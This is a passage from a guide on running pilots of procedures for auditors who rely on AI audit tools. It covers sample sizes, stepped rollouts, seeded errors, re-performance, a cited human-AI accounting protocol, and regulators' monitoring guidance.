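With six auditors in a team and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.05, or 1.25.

| | From 26% to 34% | From 26% to 54% |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors per arm if they decide independently | 510 | 45 |
| Auditors per arm with a design effect of 1.25 | 638 | 57 |
| Teams of six per arm | 107 | 10 |
| Teams of six per arm if the correlation is 0.20 | 170 | 15 |

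The 0.05 is an assumption. A firm can estimate its own figure by comparing how much auditors' results varied between and within teams in its earlier diagnosis. It should also add one or two teams per arm to the numbers in the last column, because the formula slightly underestimates how many are needed when there are few teams.

Collecting more decisions from each team helps less than adding teams. If 120 decisions from one team have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 6.95, and they provide about as much information as 17 independent decisions. At that correlation, one team's decisions can't provide more information than 20 independent ones (1 divided by 0.05), however many the team makes.

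Even the larger pilot may be too small. The calculation assumes that every auditor meets a real warning sign, as everyone did in the experiment. If only one in five does on a live engagement, detecting the rise to 54% takes about 38 teams per arm instead of 10. The 28-point gap also comes from a small experiment, which may have overstated it. If the true rise is 20 points, the firm needs 19 teams per arm even if every auditor meets a warning sign.

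Few firms could put 214 teams into a pilot of a memo. A smaller firm can pool its teams with those of other firms in its network, or give all its auditors the same practice file so that everyone encounters the warning sign. It could also adopt the memo without proof, because a memo costs little, and watch for harm. An inconclusive pilot with 20 teams wouldn't show that memos don't work.

### A stepped rollout

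Partners may object to a pilot that withholds a procedure they believe in from half the teams. In a stepped rollout, also called a stepped-wedge design, every team eventually gets the procedure, but the firm randomly assigns when each team starts. The example below shows a rollout with four groups of teams.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Old | New | New | New | New |
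| Group B | Old | Old | New | New | New |
| Group C | Old | Old | Old | New | New |
| Group D | Old | Old | Old | Old | New |

The firm should compare groups within the same period. Suppose the new procedure has no effect, but an update to the tool after period 3 raises the share of correct decisions by five points for everyone. Seven of the ten "New" cells in the table come after the update, compared with one of the ten "Old" cells. If the firm compared all the new cells with all the old ones, it would credit the procedure with three points that came from the update. Within each period, the two procedures would look the same.

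A stepped rollout needs periods that contain similar work, so testing a year-end procedure this way would take five years. It suits work that teams repeat during the year, such as testing journals for clients with different year-ends. Staff who move from Group A to Group D take the new procedure with them. The sample-size formula above doesn't apply to this design, which needs its own calculation.

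### Learning when the tool was wrong

On a live engagement, nobody knows at first which outputs are wrong. A firm can find out by having an independent auditor re-perform a random sample of the work, including items the team accepted, without seeing the tool's output or the team's decision.

Re-performance finds real mistakes, but it may find very few. Suppose the ten teams in one arm accept 1,800 all-clears and the firm re-performs 180 of them. If six are misstated, the best estimate for the whole arm is 60, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 130. The pilot would therefore detect an intervention's effect only if it were very large.

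The independent auditor must report any real misstatement to the engagement team before the partner signs the opinion. When evaluating the pilot, the firm should still count it as a misstatement the team missed.

A firm can collect more wrong outputs by seeding errors. It copies part of the audit file and plants known mistakes in the copy. For example, it might change the date on a delivery note so that a December sale belongs in January, but leave the tool's all-clear next to it. Auditors then work through the copy during the same busy weeks as the real audit, knowing that it contains mistakes but not where they are.

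The firm should plant errors only in a copy of the audit evidence, never in the live file. If someone forgot to remove an error from the live file, the false evidence might affect the opinion, or an auditor might confront the client about a mistake the firm had invented. The copy therefore needs its own storage area and a clear label on every page, and someone outside the team should keep the list of planted errors. Auditors may also find a genuine misstatement while working on the copy, so they need a way to report it to the engagement team immediately.

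The planted errors should resemble mistakes the tool really makes, which the firm can identify by re-performing its work. If they are too obvious, the pilot will make auditors look better at catching errors than they are.

### Setting the decision rule and counting the hours

The firm might set a rule that it will adopt the memo only if follow-up of real warning signs rises by at least ten percentage points, auditors accept no more of the seeded wrong all-clears than before, and the benefit justifies the extra hours. The rule should also cover what the firm will do if the result is uncertain, such as extending the pilot. Without such a rule, people who like the memo can argue for it by citing whichever measure improved.

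Suppose writing and reading the memo takes five hours per engagement, and the memo also leads to six more needless tests of an hour and a half each, for a total of 14 hours. If the firm considers a missed misstatement as bad as 20 needless tests, as in the earlier examples, each one is equivalent to 30 hours of work. The memo would then be worthwhile only if it prevented at least one missed misstatement in about every two engagements. A firm whose clients seldom have misstatements that the test could reveal might reject the memo, even if it increased follow-up.

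The pilot also takes auditors' time. The figures below are based on the assumption that every auditor spends three hours on the practice file and that an independent auditor spends an hour and a half re-performing each of 18 accepted items per team.

| Hours | 10 teams per arm | 107 teams per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Using the memo, including the extra tests | 140 | 1,498 |
| Practice file with seeded errors | 360 | 3,852 |
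| Re-performing accepted items | 540 | 5,778 |
| Total | 1,040 | 11,128 |

Most of the cost comes from finding out when the tool was wrong, so a firm may be tempted to cut that part first. Without it, the pilot could show that auditors' behavior had changed but not whether it had improved. Re-performing items for only a random half of the teams would save hours and still give an estimate for each arm.

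### How pilots go wrong

Auditors who know they are in a pilot may override the tool more often to look careful. If they do, overrides of right and wrong outputs will both rise, but d′, which measures how well auditors tell the two apart, will not. The firm can reduce this by telling auditors that it also counts needless overrides as errors, and by keeping individual results from the people who write their evaluations.

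Reasons can also become boilerplate. An auditor may write "agreed the amount to the signed order of 3 November" in the first week and "reviewed, no issues" on 40 items in a row by the sixth. Software can count repeated sentences and measure the time between opening an item and saving the reason. A firm that finds such repetition should ask for fewer reasons and check a sample of them against the documents they cite.

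If the vendor updates the tool during the pilot, the firm may end up testing two tools. A sudden change in the share of items the tool flags, on the same date in both arms, suggests an update even if nobody announced one. The firm should keep the same version throughout if it can. Otherwise, it should record which version produced each output and analyze the results from before and after the change separately.

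| Other problem | The sign | What the firm can do |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors spread the new procedure | Results in the old-procedure arm drift toward those in the new one | Record who moves between teams, and randomize groups that share staff |
| Busy teams drop out | More teams are missing from one arm than from the other | Collect the main measure from every team, even those that stopped using the procedure |
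| The old procedure changes too | Managers in the old-procedure arm start asking new questions | Write down the old procedure at the start and check it halfway |

### A protocol that still needs a pilot

One candidate for a pilot combines several interventions. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a rule-based protocol for accountants who use a language model for difficult judgments. It has four steps:

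1. The accountant records an estimate, the evidence for it and a confidence level before seeing the model's output.
2. The software then shows the model's conclusion, with a link to the source of each claim and a list of missing information and unresolved assumptions.
3. The accountant answers three questions about whether they agree, what evidence either side overlooked and where their reasoning differs.
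4. The accountant writes and signs a conclusion, which may differ from the model's.

Other rules set how much of the work the model should do. The model can lead on work that someone can check by tracing or recalculating, such as a fixed loan-loss calculation, but a person leads when the work requires choosing between defensible assumptions. Two coders applied these rules to 20 invented cases. Both clearly classified the work in 12 cases, and they agreed on 11 of those. A firm would need a person to decide how to divide the work in the remaining nine of the 20.

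The researchers state that they have no evidence that the protocol improves judgment. They mostly tested its software. In one test, they searched 1,406 pages of three banks' annual reports for the sources of 18 figures, and the right page came first for 13. One of the other five was a £36 million loss allowance on a category of Barclays' mortgages. The first result was a page where £36 million was the total of a different adjustment, and an accountant who followed a source link like that would find the right number in the wrong table. The program that checks records also accepted an invented record whose written claim and linked source described different measures, so a complete record doesn't show that anyone checked the evidence properly.

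Huang and colleagues also warn that accountants may answer the questions as a formality or cling to a mistaken first estimate. They want practitioners to agree on the smallest improvement worth having and the extra time they would accept before anyone chooses a sample size for a trial. Their planning figure of 225 participants per arm is hypothetical and treats participants as independent. With the team size and correlation used above, each of the four arms they outline would need 47 teams.

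Everyone in that trial would record a first estimate, so the trial could not show whether that step helps. Piloting the whole protocol has a similar problem, because a good result wouldn't show which steps to keep. The steps take time, so a firm could begin with the three questions, which it can test by comparing teams that answer them with teams that see the same output without them.

### What to monitor after adoption

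A good pilot result can fade as staff leave, the tool changes and a new step becomes routine. The firm can track this by giving auditors practice files with a few seeded errors every quarter. Suppose auditors accepted 30% of the wrong all-clears at the end of the pilot. If the firm plants 40 each quarter and the rate holds, they should accept about 12. If the decisions are independent, they would accept 18 or more by chance in only about 3% of quarters, so a count that high would justify an investigation.

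When the FRC reviewed UK firms, none formally measured how their tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025) reports that KPMG UK's head of audit quality responded by calling the effect on quality "a subjective matter" and saying that the firm carefully monitors the adoption of its tools. Judging an audit's overall quality is partly subjective, but counting how many planted errors auditors catch is much less so. High adoption could also mean that auditors accept whatever the tools produce.

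The FRC encouraged firms to set policies or metrics for evaluating how tools affect audit quality. Its more detailed 2026 guidance suggests monitoring the quality and consistency of outputs, patterns of failure, unexpected behavior and the effect on audit quality. It also lists reasons to recertify a tool, including a material update, a different use, performance problems and the passage of time. These are suggestions, and the law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that the guidance creates no new auditing standards.

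Most of these items concern the tool rather than its users. But the guidance also says a firm may want stricter controls on a tool's use if a pilot shows that teams don't consistently use it appropriately, or if reviewers may not reliably spot its mistakes. Seeded errors and re-performance can provide evidence on both points.

International guidance is still incomplete. The IAASB published the first of four non-binding guides on AI-enabled tools in November 2026 and expects to issue the rest during 2027, according to Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026). The fourth will cover monitoring and remediation after deployment.
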